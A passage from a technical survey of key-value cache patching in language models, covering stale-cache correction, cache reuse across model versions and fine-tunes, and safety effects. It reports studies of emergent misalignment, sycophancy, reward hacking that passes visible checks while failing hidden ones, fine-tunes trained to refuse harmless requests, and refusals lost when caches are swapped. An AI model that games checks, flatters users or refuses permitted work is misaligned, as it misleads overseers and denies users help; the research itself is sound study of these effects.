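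The early experiment closest to cache patching found that a fact was still stored at the word that stated it. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B a context in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They replaced the residual vectors of one country's name at every layer with those of another country's name and froze the rest of the context. For later tokens, this is equivalent to swapping the name's cache entries. The model then answered with the new country's capital for the person whose country was replaced, and still answered correctly for the other.

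The entries also encode which person each country belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the vectors for the first and second countries, then added it to one and subtracted it from the other. Accuracy fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03, because the model now paired each person with the wrong country. Doing the same with random vectors had almost no effect. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models gather information about a whole group of linked entities at the group's last entity.

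### What happens when one field changes

In Li's running example, a shop's policy allows a customer-service agent to cancel an order only if its status is pending. The model processes the whole prompt with the status "pending", and then the status changes to "shipped". The correct action is now to refuse. Li compared four versions of the cache just before the answer:

| Cache state | What it contains | Recovery |
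|---|---|---|
| Stale | All entries computed with the old status | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | New entries for the status, old entries after it | −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, near 0 in most others |
| Full-downstream | Everything after the status recomputed | 1.0 |
| Oracle | A fresh prefill with the new status | 1 by definition |

When only the status was refreshed, the model still cancelled the order. In a similar prompt about account permissions, the changed value took up two of about 958 tokens, and nearly all the others came after it.

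Recomputing everything from the field onwards gives the oracle cache, so the full-downstream result is expected. The field-only result is more informative because it measures the field's direct effect on the answer. In these prompts, almost all of the field's influence passes through later prompt tokens.

According to Li, the model applies the rule to the status while still reading the prompt and stores the result in the cache entries of later tokens. The token that produces the answer then reads these entries, which Li calls notes.

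### A conclusion or a copy?

A simpler possibility is that later tokens just copy the word "pending". Probing their states cannot show whether this happens, because traces of the input appear almost everywhere. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) compared prompts that differ in a single word. In the small model Ouro-1.4B, a probe at the last prompt token could identify a colour word from an irrelevant sentence with at least 99% accuracy.

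Li therefore kept the field identical and changed one word in the rule so that the field required the opposite action. Patching only the changed word's cache entries had no effect, but patching all the entries after it transferred the whole decision. So the later entries must contain more than a copy of the field, but they could hold copies of both the field and the changed word, which the final token could then combine.

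A further test by Li better distinguishes a stored conclusion from copies of the field or the rule word. Li took prompts that combined both field values with both versions of the rule, and computed the average difference between those that called for one action and those that called for the other. Each field value and rule word appears equally often in both groups, so copies of them average out. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping only the component along this direction at a single position recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.07 in Mistral-7B, and near zero in Qwen3-8B. These results are evidence that some models store the conclusion itself, but the swapped component accounts for only part of the decision.

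The table gives the main controls for five models from four families. The last two rows are fractions of the model's depth.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, changed rule word only | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Recovery, everything after that word | 1.004 | 1.009 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| Recovery, eight selected later positions | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
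| Recovery, eight random later positions | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Depth at which a probe first reads the conclusion | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Depth at which the final token settles on its answer | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

In the Qwen and Llama models, eight positions chosen for their individual effects carry most of the decision. In the prompts Li examined closely, these positions were mainly the punctuation at the end of the rule and parts of the final instruction. In Gemma and Mistral, eight random positions already recover about half of the decision, so either the information is spread widely or the decision is easy to change. Li tested these two models on a different task, which may explain some of the difference. Mistral's field-only recovery was also higher, at 0.137, so the field's direct contribution is well above the 1% that Li gives as a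 general limit.

The depths fit a sequence in which the conclusion appears at later prompt tokens before the final token reads it, but they were measured differently. The first is the layer where a trained probe begins to work. The second is the layer from which the final token's state, translated directly into vocabulary scores, consistently favours the eventual answer. A probe can detect information before it shows up in those scores, so the true gap between the depths may be smaller.

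In the last control, Li left the field intact and overwrote the later entries with ones that implied the opposite action. The model acted on the false conclusion in those entries, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. This control is close to the field-only experiment, because both caches combine a field that implies one action with later entries that imply the other. It therefore mostly confirms the first result.

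Li also looked for the attention heads that read the stored conclusion. Patching twelve heads at the final token recovered 0.72 to 0.82 of the decision in the four families, while patching random heads recovered almost nothing. Li then exchanged the selected positions with those from a prompt with the opposite conclusion, which moved the decision by 0.68 to 0.82. Exchanging all the other later positions moved it by 0.18 to 0.32, so Li's summary that "everything else is interchangeable" is too strong. Both experiments used twelve prompts per model.

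### Does it hold for other prompts?

Li repeated the field-only test on other kinds of prompt. Recovery stayed between −0.012 and 0.054 for two-step lookups and for policies written in conversational language. When the question asked only for the field's value, recovery was between 0.25 and 0.63. That fits Feng and Steinhardt's result, in which the answer depended directly on the country's name.

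The largest model tested, Llama-3.1-70B, is a more serious exception. When Li changed a fact inside a block of user memory, refreshing that fact alone recovered 0.55 of the decision. Li presents this as the same mechanism, and recomputing later tokens as well did raise recovery to 0.94. But in the smaller models, refreshing the fact alone recovered almost nothing.

Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) provide the best independent replication in *Contiguity, Not Importance*. They inserted short artificial records into about 5,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. One record assigns a subject one of two aliases, and a table after it lists a value for each alias. They then changed the alias in the cached text and asked the model for the subject's value.

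Refreshing the alias and 32 random later positions recovered 0.078 of the shift towards the new answer in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.004 in both Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. When the edit changed the answer text itself, the same procedure recovered at least 0.98. The distinction between stated and derived answers therefore holds in a second laboratory's data. The model must also have connected the subject to a row of the table before being asked about it, because it processed the question only after the edit.

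Mao and colleagues also confirmed that a few positions can carry a derived answer. Copying eight selected positions from a correct cache recovered 0.92 to 0.97. But in their diagnostics, most of the effect came from content words, which a method that chose punctuation and other structural tokens missed. Together with Chauhan and colleagues' results, this suggests that conclusions are often stored at delimiters in Li's prompts, but not in prompts generally.

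#### Arithmetic gives the opposite result

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine models on problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on the prompt identified the intermediate value B in 50.5% of cases and the answer A in 17.9%. During the chain of thought, both figures rose above 97%. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models work out these values only while writing the chain of thought.

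Merin retested this by patching, since a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without a chain of thought. Merin took the five tokens between the equation for B and the last token before the answer, and replaced their states at every layer with those from a problem with a different B. The pairs of problems were chosen so that, if those states stored B, the model would output a number that was neither problem's answer. That number appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs per type. When Merin instead patched the changed digit, it appeared in 88% to 90%.

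The score for the five tokens can be compared with the score for Li's later entries, and it is near zero where Li's was about 1. The digit's score is not comparable with Li's field-only score, because Merin's patch let later tokens respond to the change. A second set of problems, which would also reveal a stored final answer, gave about 8%, mostly from the equals sign just before the answer. So the model may prepare a little of the answer in advance, but it takes most of what it needs directly from the original digits.

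Merin also asked for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without naming the country. Patching the last token of the city's name with that of a city in another country changed the answer in 82% to 84% of prompts. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country at the last prompt token with at least 92% accuracy, but patching that token had no effect up to layer 20.

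Part of the disagreement comes from the order of the text. A model cannot store a conclusion before it has read everything the conclusion depends on. A city's name is enough to determine the country, so the model can store the country at the name. In the account-permissions prompt the rule comes after the field, and in Mao and colleagues' records the table comes after the alias, so the model has to store the conclusion later in the text. If the rule came first, the model could form the conclusion at the field, and refreshing the field might be enough.

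The five later tokens could have held B, so order does not explain the arithmetic result. Merin's model used the digits until about layer 23 of 28, which may leave too few layers for another position to store the result and pass it on. Li's prompts also have far more text in which a model could store and pass on a result. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

There is less evidence from ordinary prompts. Li reports that an agent with a stale cache acted on the outdated value in the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted passages from the context of questions in four public datasets. Recomputing 5% of the later tokens gave better answers than correcting positions alone, so outdated entries also affect answers on natural text. Neither experiment measures how much the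 answer depended directly on the changed words.

### Correcting a stale conclusion

The simplest edit, which changes only the field, can work if the model writes a chain of thought before acting. On Li's tasks, Qwen3-8B never acted correctly after this edit when it had to answer at once, but always did when it reasoned first. As it generates reasoning tokens, the model can attend to the updated field and apply the rule again. This moves some of the computation to decoding. In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 reasoning tokens after the edit, compared with 249 after a fresh prefill.

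Other models may be less likely to abandon an early conclusion. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a reasoning model's internal states whether it would call a tool, in some cases before its first reasoning token. Steering those states reversed 7% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the reversal. A stale conclusion could presumably influence reasoning in the same way. In Li's user-memory tests, several Qwen3 models answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time when only the field was edited and the model reasoned before answering, but on Llama-3.1-8B an appended correction worked significantly better.

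Such a correction is a line near the end of the prompt saying that the status has changed and giving its new value. The model computes entries for this line with the rule still available in the cache, and the final token can attend to them. The old entries remain, so the correction has to outweigh them, which it did in all eight of Li's test tasks without any reasoning. Restating the value worked about as well as an explicit override. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the correct action to 0.81.

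Appending also preserves prefix caching. In Li's test on a live server with a policy of about 8,000 tokens, 98.5% of prefix lookups succeeded, compared with 1% when the new value replaced the old one inside the policy. The 90th-percentile wait for a first token was 53 to 398 times shorter. Most of this improvement comes from keeping changes at the end. Putting all changeable fields at the end from the start would have the same benefit, and Li found it equally accurate, but developers must know in advance which fields will change.

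Errors do not seem to accumulate over repeated corrections. Li switched an access level on every turn of a 28-turn conversation and appended a correction each time. The output scores stayed close to those of a full recomputation, with no downward trend, though the chosen actions matched in only 79% to 99% of turns.

Li also tried changing the model's weights with LoRA, which trains small updates to frozen weights, and with ROME, which rewrites single facts. Both methods produced the right action for the shipped order, but they also made the model refuse to cancel any of the other orders that were still pending, and changed half of a set of unrelated decisions.

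#### Recomputing only a few positions

Mao and colleagues found that recomputing only the eight positions that carry the conclusion does little to repair it. Copying those positions from a correct cache recovered 0.92 to 0.97, but recomputing them in place recovered only 0.01 to 0.21. A copied entry brings in information from a fully correct cache, whereas a recomputed token attends to neighbours that are still out of date. Patching can therefore show where a conclusion is stored, but it provides little evidence about what is needed to rebuild it.

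Recomputing the 32 tokens right after the edit worked much better, with a recovery of 0.94 to 1.01, because this window rebuilt the whole chain from the alias to the answer in order. Recomputing these tokens was also 13 to 21 times faster than a full prefill. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens away, recovery dropped to between 0.01 and 0.09. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern after deletions. With 2% of the later tokens recomputed, Qwen3-8B answered 7.3% of questions correctly when the recomputed tokens were scattered and 89.6% when they formed coherent passages.

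### Moving a cached passage

Li also tested caching a block of instructions once, on its own, and splicing it into new prompts. In twelve models, the resulting output scores had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those of a full prefill. The time to the first token fell by a factor of 3 for a block of 2,000 tokens and 13.9 for one of 32,000. Splicing requires rotating the keys to their new positions. In a test with stored user memory, decisions matched those of a full prefill in 78% of cases with the rotation and 18% without it.

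This works even though models store conclusions in the cache, because the request comes after the inserted block. The model processes the request normally, with access to the instructions, and can draw its conclusion there. The cache entries for the block's first tokens are slightly wrong because they were computed without the text that now precedes them. In Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing a single token at the boundary raised the similarity from 0.94 to 0.994.

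Li also tested the method on real material, inserting long multi-session conversations as cached memory and asking 1,540 questions about them. Accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of a full prefill in three Qwen3 models and 2.7 points lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

Computing blocks separately fails when one block depends on another. Li wrote memories in which one line named the setting that governed a request and another line gave that setting's value. With both lines in the same block, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with a full prefill in 76% of cases. With the lines in separately computed blocks, agreement fell to 46%, because the second block had never attended to the first. In a test on Mistral-7B, splitting two unrelated facts caused a drop of only four percentage points.

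The attention design determines whether any of this is possible. Grouped-query attention needs no changes. With multi-head latent attention, Li rotated only the position-dependent part, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite then made the same decisions as it did after a full prefill every time. Sliding-window models normally discard older entries. When Li kept those entries and relied on the mask, agreement reached 0.93 to 0.94 in agent tests, but a block longer than the window still lost accuracy.

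In hybrid models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the ordinary attention layers can reuse a moved block, but the recurrent layers must process its text again, so moving it saves less computation. In DeepSeek-V4, the smallest unit that can be edited or moved would be a merged group of tokens, but Li only analysed this case and did not implement it. A correction can still be appended in purely recurrent models because it is ordinary text, though it worked only weakly in Li's test of one such model.

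## Swapping caches between versions of a model

So far the patched entries have mostly come from the same model reading a different text. Patching can also use two versions of a model on the same text, with one processing the prompt and the other generating the answer from the resulting cache. This can show whether fine-tuning changes a behaviour by altering how the model processes the prompt or how it picks the words of the answer. Companies that run several versions of a model also have a practical reason to try this, because sharing one cache saves computation.

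### Copying a cache between a fine-tune and its base model

Loos and Eberle used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of 12 tasks. They copied caches between each fine-tuned model and its base model, which here means the chat model before this fine-tuning. Both versions have the same layers and split text into the same tokens, so the cache entries fit without conversion.

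Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model (denoising) tests whether that cache is sufficient to produce the new behaviour. Copying the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model (noising) tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache for that behaviour. Loos and Eberle ran both tests at three levels.

| Level | Entries from the source | Entries the target computes for itself |
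|---|---|---|
| Prompt without its last token | All prompt tokens except the last | The last prompt token and the answer |
| Whole prompt | All prompt tokens | The answer |
| Everything | All prompt and answer tokens | Only the current token, until the source's entry replaces it |

Even when the source model supplies the whole cache, the target model picks each token of the answer. The source then processes that token, and its keys and values replace the target's before the next step. A behaviour that transfers only when the whole cache is replaced does not come from the prompt's entries alone, because the source's weights have also processed the answer.

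### Conventions and dispositions transfer, capabilities mostly do not

Four of the tasks train response conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number. Another four train dispositions, one of which is sycophancy, meaning here that the model endorses a user's false claims. The other three are versions of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice leads a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. One version uses bad medical advice, another risky financial advice, and the third encouragement of extreme sports. The last four tasks train capabilities: turning shipping records into structured data (JSON), parsing English requests into trees of labels, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

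The base model generally adopted the conventions when it used the fine-tune's cache. Lowercase writing on Qwen2.5-7B was the clearest case of partial transfer, levelling off at about 48% of answers. Dispositions also transferred substantially if the patch included the last prompt token or the answer. Capabilities generally did not transfer, apart from a partial effect in the phonetic tasks.

In the other direction, most conventions and dispositions disappeared when the fine-tune ran on the base model's cache. The capabilities mostly survived as long as the fine-tune computed its own entries for the answer. Loos and Eberle sort the results by whether the fine-tune's cache is sufficient and whether the fine-tune relies on it:

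| | Fine-tune relies on its cache | Fine-tune does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models) | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache is insufficient** | Misalignment on the Qwen models, if the patch omits the last prompt token | JSON, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

The single entry at the top right is weak evidence that a behaviour can be in both places. Llama's base model already reasons step by step fairly often, so this behaviour would partly survive with either cache.

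To measure misalignment, Loos and Eberle had a judge model grade answers on a five-point scale and counted those that scored 4 or 5. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave such answers 7.2% of the time, and its base model 0.0%. When the fine-tuned model supplied every cache entry, the base model's rate rose to 4.8%, a recovery of 0.67. The rates are low, and at this level the fine-tuned weights also process the answer, so the result shows that the base model will express misalignment that reaches it through the cache, but not that the prompt's entries alone account for two thirds of the effect.

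The split between the groups of tasks probably reflects what the base model could already do. A prompt asking for German or lowercase text gets similar results to the fine-tuning. But the JSON task uses key names and codes that appear only in the training data, and the parsing task has 117 intents and 77 slot labels that the prompt never lists. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA training may act like a learned steering vector, stored in the prompt's cache entries, that activates behaviour the base model can already express. On that view, a fine-tune's cache can only activate skills the target already has.

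This describes only what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache, which can hold more. Loos and Eberle cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which keys and values optimised directly for reasoning tasks matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

### Most of the effect comes from a few template tokens

In a chat prompt, a system prompt usually comes before the user's message, and a chat template adds markers that show where each turn starts and ends. The last of these markers form the assistant header, after which the model begins its answer. The template tokens are the same in every conversation.

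To find which positions matter, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time from the start of the text. At each step they compared the target's next-token probabilities with those of the two unpatched models, using

s(k) = D_base(k) / (D_ft(k) + D_base(k)).

Here k is the number of positions supplied by the source. D_base and D_ft are the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of the patched model's probabilities from those of the base model and the fine-tune. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. A score of 0 means the patched model predicts like the base model, and a score of 1 means it predicts like the fine-tune. If D_base is 3 and D_ft is 1, the score is 0.75.

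On Qwen2.5-7B, several behaviours had moved much of the way towards those of the fine-tuned model by the end of the system prompt, with jumps at template tokens and at "Qwen,". Adding the user's message changed little. The template tokens between the message and the answer, especially the last one, shifted behaviour further, and this shift was large for the dispositions.

Qwen3.5-4B has no system prompt in this setup, and nine template tokens separate the user's message from the answer. For conventions and dispositions, almost all of the shift came from those nine tokens. When the fine-tuned model supplied the cached state for everything before them, the base model still scored between 0.02 and 0.17. Qwen3.5-4B mostly uses linear attention, so the patch mainly replaced its recurrent state.

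These pivotal tokens all appeared in every training example, so training can reduce the model's error by changing how it processes them. That change affects any later conversation that contains them. The result fits the finding that models store conclusions at later prompt tokens, although here the stored information is a habit learned in training rather than something derived from the current prompt.

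The score has two weaknesses as a measure of where a behaviour is stored. It gives only the ratio of the two divergences, so a patched model that is far from both versions can score the same as one that is close to both. The sweep also runs from left to right, so the jump at each token depends on which entries are already in place. The same token might add more or less if patched on its own.

Other work supports the idea that template positions matter. Loos and Eberle cite Minder and colleagues, who recovered much of a chat model's output distribution by using its internal states only at template tokens and the pretrained model's states everywhere else. Loos and Eberle note that finding the same positions in several studies does not establish that the mechanism is the same.

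### Stronger training makes a fine-tune less dependent on its cache

The main experiments used one LoRA recipe with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle varied it for the German task on Qwen2.5-7B, with patches that left out the last prompt token. At every tested rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the fine-tune's cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time.

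Whether the fine-tune relied on its own cache depended much more on the training recipe. With learning rates up to 10⁻⁵, the German fine-tune stopped answering in German when it ran on the base model's cache. It still used German in 64% of answers at 10⁻⁴ and in 86% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The refusal fine-tune still refused in every case at 10⁻⁴. So training at a high learning rate seems to let the weights that generate the answer produce these conventions without the fine-tune's cache, although the cache can still carry them.

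Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, followed nearly the same pattern at lower learning rates. The share of German answers on the base model's cache rose from 11% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 60% at 10⁻⁵ and 97% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying these learning rates by 7.7 makes the curve almost coincide with the one for LoRA. Developers normally use a rate roughly ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, so in practice the two methods may differ less than a comparison at equal rates suggests.

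The cache also had less effect on the base model at the highest learning rates. The full fine-tune trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵ answered almost entirely in German on its own, but the base model produced German in only 21% of its answers when given that fine-tune's cache.

The rank of the LoRA update, which limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix, mattered less. Even at rank 1, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model use German in 68% to 70% of answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, fine-tunes of every rank stopped using German when given the base model's cache. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they still used it in 10% to 17% of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65% for rank 512.

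Misalignment reacted differently to full fine-tuning, where it seems to need both the altered cache and the altered weights. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time. The base models did so at most 1% of the time when given the fine-tuned models' prompt caches, and the fine-tuned models did so at most 2% of the time when given the base models' caches. The capabilities stayed in the same category. Even at a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the cache did not enable the base model to do JSON extraction or parsing.

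### Limiting what training changes at the template positions

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a behaviour learned from narrow data spreads to unrelated questions through the cached entries at a few fixed positions that all prompts share. If so, restoring those entries should stop the spread, which the paper tests on emergent misalignment.

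Loos and Eberle report that they restored alignment in a misaligned fine-tune by replacing its cache entries at all positions before the user's message with the base model's. The same replacement also made a model that had learned to give terse answers write long ones again, so the effect is not specific to misalignment.

The paper turns this into a training method by adding a penalty that keeps the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's while the rest of the model learns the task. This reduced the unwanted generalisation. The penalty could also weaken behaviour the developer wants to apply everywhere, such as refusing dangerous requests, if that behaviour spreads through the same positions.

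*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with four of the same authors, examines which template positions matter. The researchers trained models to show a behaviour under one fixed system prompt and then tested them under others. The behaviours included reward hacking, which in this test means writing code that passes the visible checks but fails hidden ones, and mentioning goblins. They defined a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts.

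They then patched the base model's residual stream into each fine-tune during prefill, one layer at a time. The patch had more effect at the system prompt and user header for narrow behaviours, and at the assistant header for broad ones. This makes sense because the assistant header stays the same when the system prompt changes.

This seems to conflict with the piggyback experiment, which removed a broad behaviour by patching only positions before the user's message. The difference in method may explain the conflict. Patching all layers at positions before the message also changes what the assistant header attends to during prefill, so it can indirectly correct the header's entries, whereas patching one layer leaves many of the fine-tune's other changes in place. This explanation is compatible with the Loos and Eberle sweeps, in which both the system prompt and the final template tokens affected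 the output.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty that constrains the model's probabilities instead of its cache entries. The penalty uses the KL divergence to keep a reference persona (the character a model adopts under a given prompt) close to its original form. In reinforcement learning, it cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every tested prompt, while the model kept its accuracy gains. Protecting the template entries is therefore not the only way to contain a behaviour.

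### Reusing another model's cache to save computation

Operators often need several models to process the same text. One model may write a program that a second model tests, or an updated chatbot may continue a conversation that its earlier version began. Normally, each model has to run its own prefill. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much time reusing a cache could save, using Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 processor. Loading a finished cache for 40,000 tokens took 0.08 seconds, while computing it took 4 seconds.

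The tests covered question answering, summarisation and coding, using eight pairs of models. The two models in each pair were derived from the same original model. The target, which received the cache, was always better at the task than the source, which supplied it. When the target used the source's whole cache, it still did better than the source alone, but it lost much of its advantage. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several passages, the target's score fell by more than half in most pairs.

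The damage was uneven across layers. Liu and colleagues reused one layer's entries at a time while the target model computed all the others. On average, reusing entries reduced the score by more than 10% in only 11% of layers, and these critical layers were largely the same across inputs for a given pair of models. *DroidSpeak* therefore finds the critical layers in advance, recomputes their entries and reuses the rest. It achieved up to four times the throughput and about 3.1 times faster prefill, with negligible loss of quality.

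Testing one layer at a time probably understates how many need recomputing, because all the other layers in each test are correct. *LRAgent* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, reports that the method's best trade-off comes from recomputing about a third of the layers, or 11 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Recomputing a layer's entries requires the residual vectors that enter it, which take up extra memory if the system stores them.

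The losses in *DroidSpeak* seem to contradict the finding that capabilities depend little on the cache. They are also much larger than the losses Loos and Eberle report from a study by Rajput, in which LoRA fine-tunes for question answering and mathematics lost only a few points when they used a shared base-model cache. The models in *DroidSpeak* may differ more from one another than a light LoRA fine-tune does from its base model. The kind of task matters too, because HotpotQA requires a model to extract facts from a long text and so depends on how well the cache entries represent that text, whereas transcribing a short Georgian word depends mainly on rules that the target's weights have learned.

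Reuse becomes harder when the surrounding text changes as well. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) compared methods for repairing the caches of documents that were cached separately and then combined in a new prompt. Using caches written by another version of the model changed most methods' F1 scores by less than 0.02, on top of any loss from combining the documents. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. One method that depends on a trained adapter lost up to 0.146, and retraining the adapter for the other version took about 20 GPU-hours.

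A cache can even be moved between unrelated models if software translates it. In *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a module to convert cache entries from Llama-3.1-70B for use by Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen scored 44.0% with the converted cache and 45.7% with its own, while the delay fell from 899 to 138 milliseconds, not counting Llama's prefill. The similar accuracy does not show that Qwen would behave the same way in other respects.

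### What changes after a model update

In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) tested cache reuse across four updates that changed a model's weights through further training but kept its architecture and size. They gave the newer version the older version's cache and had it look up a value in a long list of records. The table gives results for lists of 32,000 tokens, with 192 questions per update. The last column is what they call the harmful flip rate, the share of answers that were right with the newer version's own cache but wrong with the older version's.

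| Update | Accuracy with own cache | Accuracy with older cache | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.46% | 90.62% | 4.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.92% | 97.92% | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.52% | 31.25% | 26.53% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.21% | 13.02% | 78.30% |

The third row shows why average accuracy is a poor test of compatibility. With the older cache, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 corrected 24 wrong answers but missed 13 of the 49 questions it had previously answered correctly. Its average accuracy rose even though it had become unreliable on those 49.

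Tao and colleagues observe that the larger models with better retrieval also kept more of their correct answers. But the experiment covered only four updates, too few to separate this pattern from differences in the amount of retraining between versions. The Qwen update, for example, replaced a model that wrote out its reasoning first with one that answers directly.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a chat model made by training the pretrained model Flash-Base to follow instructions. In another test, Flash-Base was given the chat model's cache. With its own cache, Flash-Base usually repeated the question and scored 0%. With the chat model's cache and no change to its weights, it scored 91.15% on lists of 2,000 tokens and 35.42% on lists of 32,000 tokens.

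The cached text contained both the records and an instruction to return only the value. Most likely, Flash-Base could already retrieve values but did not answer in the required form, and the chat model's cache supplied that form. The result is therefore not evidence that a cache can transfer a new capability. It matches the result for German and lowercase writing, although Flash-Base is a far larger model and also selects compressed entries for attention.

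On ordinary questions, the effect of giving the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash the older version's cache varied by test. Its F1 score, out of 100, fell from 69.3 to 66.3 on HotpotQA and from 61.7 to 54.7 on 2WikiMQA, both of which require combining facts from several passages. The score hardly changed on MultiFieldQA, at 45.9 and 46.2, but only 41.2% of the answers there were identical with the two caches. In one 2WikiMQA example, the model had to say where a man's father died. It answered Washington with its own cache, but with the older one it answered St. Louis, which the text connected with the son.

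Tao and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions differed between the two caches, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. In the retrieval task, the difference rose from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32,000. When the model continued ordinary documents, the difference stayed between 3.04 and 3.64. They suggest that grammar and nearby words are enough to keep its predictions stable in ordinary documents, whereas the model can get an arbitrary value only from the cache.

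Errors from an older cache also spread as the target processes the question. At layer 37, replacing only that layer's cache changed the attention output by 0.019 in relative squared error. Keeping the target's own cache at that layer, but using the residual states produced by reuse in earlier layers, changed it by 0.473. So by this depth, the question tokens carried most of the error. In four cases where reuse had lost the right answer, restoring the cache in layers 36 to 42 recovered only one, while restoring the attention outputs in those layers recovered all four.

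*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also found, in tests on five pairs of sibling models, that transferring caches directly between siblings can change answers. It recommends testing cache reuse on the questions the system will face. Testing ordinary task accuracy would still miss changes in safety behaviour.

### When safety behaviour depends on the cache

*To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to refuse harmful requests, uses a cache computed by its pretrained predecessor. According to Loos and Eberle, most of the tested models became more harmful, and reusing the predecessor's values mattered more than reusing its keys. This suggests that the lost safety behaviour depended more on what the prompt's cache entries contain than on which tokens the model attends to.

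This result is consistent with the behavior of the models fine-tuned to refuse, which stopped refusing when they used the base model's cache, unless their fine-tuning had been strong. The comparison is indirect because those models had learned to refuse harmless requests. In both cases, though, the tendency to refuse depended on how the model had processed the prompt.

A safety evaluation normally uses the same weights for prefill and decoding. If another version fills the cache in deployment, the evaluation has tested a different system. A model that passed every test may then refuse less often, because the cache lacks the entries that would have triggered a refusal. The mismatch can also add a behaviour. A base model with a misalignment rate of 0.0% reached 4.8% on a fine-tune's cache. Capability tests have the same limitation. Flash-Base's score of 0% on its own cache was a poor predictor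 of its performance on the chat model's cache, though a more suitable prompt might have revealed the same ability.

A swap can also make a model safer. Loos and Eberle suggest running a fine-tuned model on its base model's cache to suppress emergent misalignment. But their results on learning rate and the loss of refusals in *To Cache or Not to Cache* show that this is unreliable as a general safeguard, because the same swap may remove desirable behaviour and fail to remove harmful behaviour that was strongly trained.

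It is still unclear how much safety would be lost by swapping caches between a model and its routine update. A pretrained model lacks the refusal training that its instruction-tuned successor has had, so swapping their caches is a severe test. Two successive chat models have both had such training and would probably lose less. *DroidSpeak*, *KVShareArena* and the DeepSeek case study measure task performance and speed, not safety. The experiments by Loos and Eberle do cover behaviour, but only in models of up to eight billion parameters with narrow fine-tuning.

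An operator who plans to reuse caches can test the exact pair of versions, in the direction the cache will move. Comparing answers prompt by prompt would reveal lost refusals that a stable average hides, just as it revealed lost answers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests should include long conversations, since an older cache that works for a short request may fail on a long one. These tests cannot cover accidental swaps, such as when serving software mixes up two LoRA adapters.

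Some systems avoid the mismatch by design. *ICaRus* treats a transformer as two parts, one that produces the cache and one that predicts tokens from it. Fine-tuning changes only the second part, so all fine-tunes share the same cache. An evaluation of such a fine-tune therefore uses the cache it will have in deployment, provided that the first part stays the same.

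## Steering a model by writing to its cache

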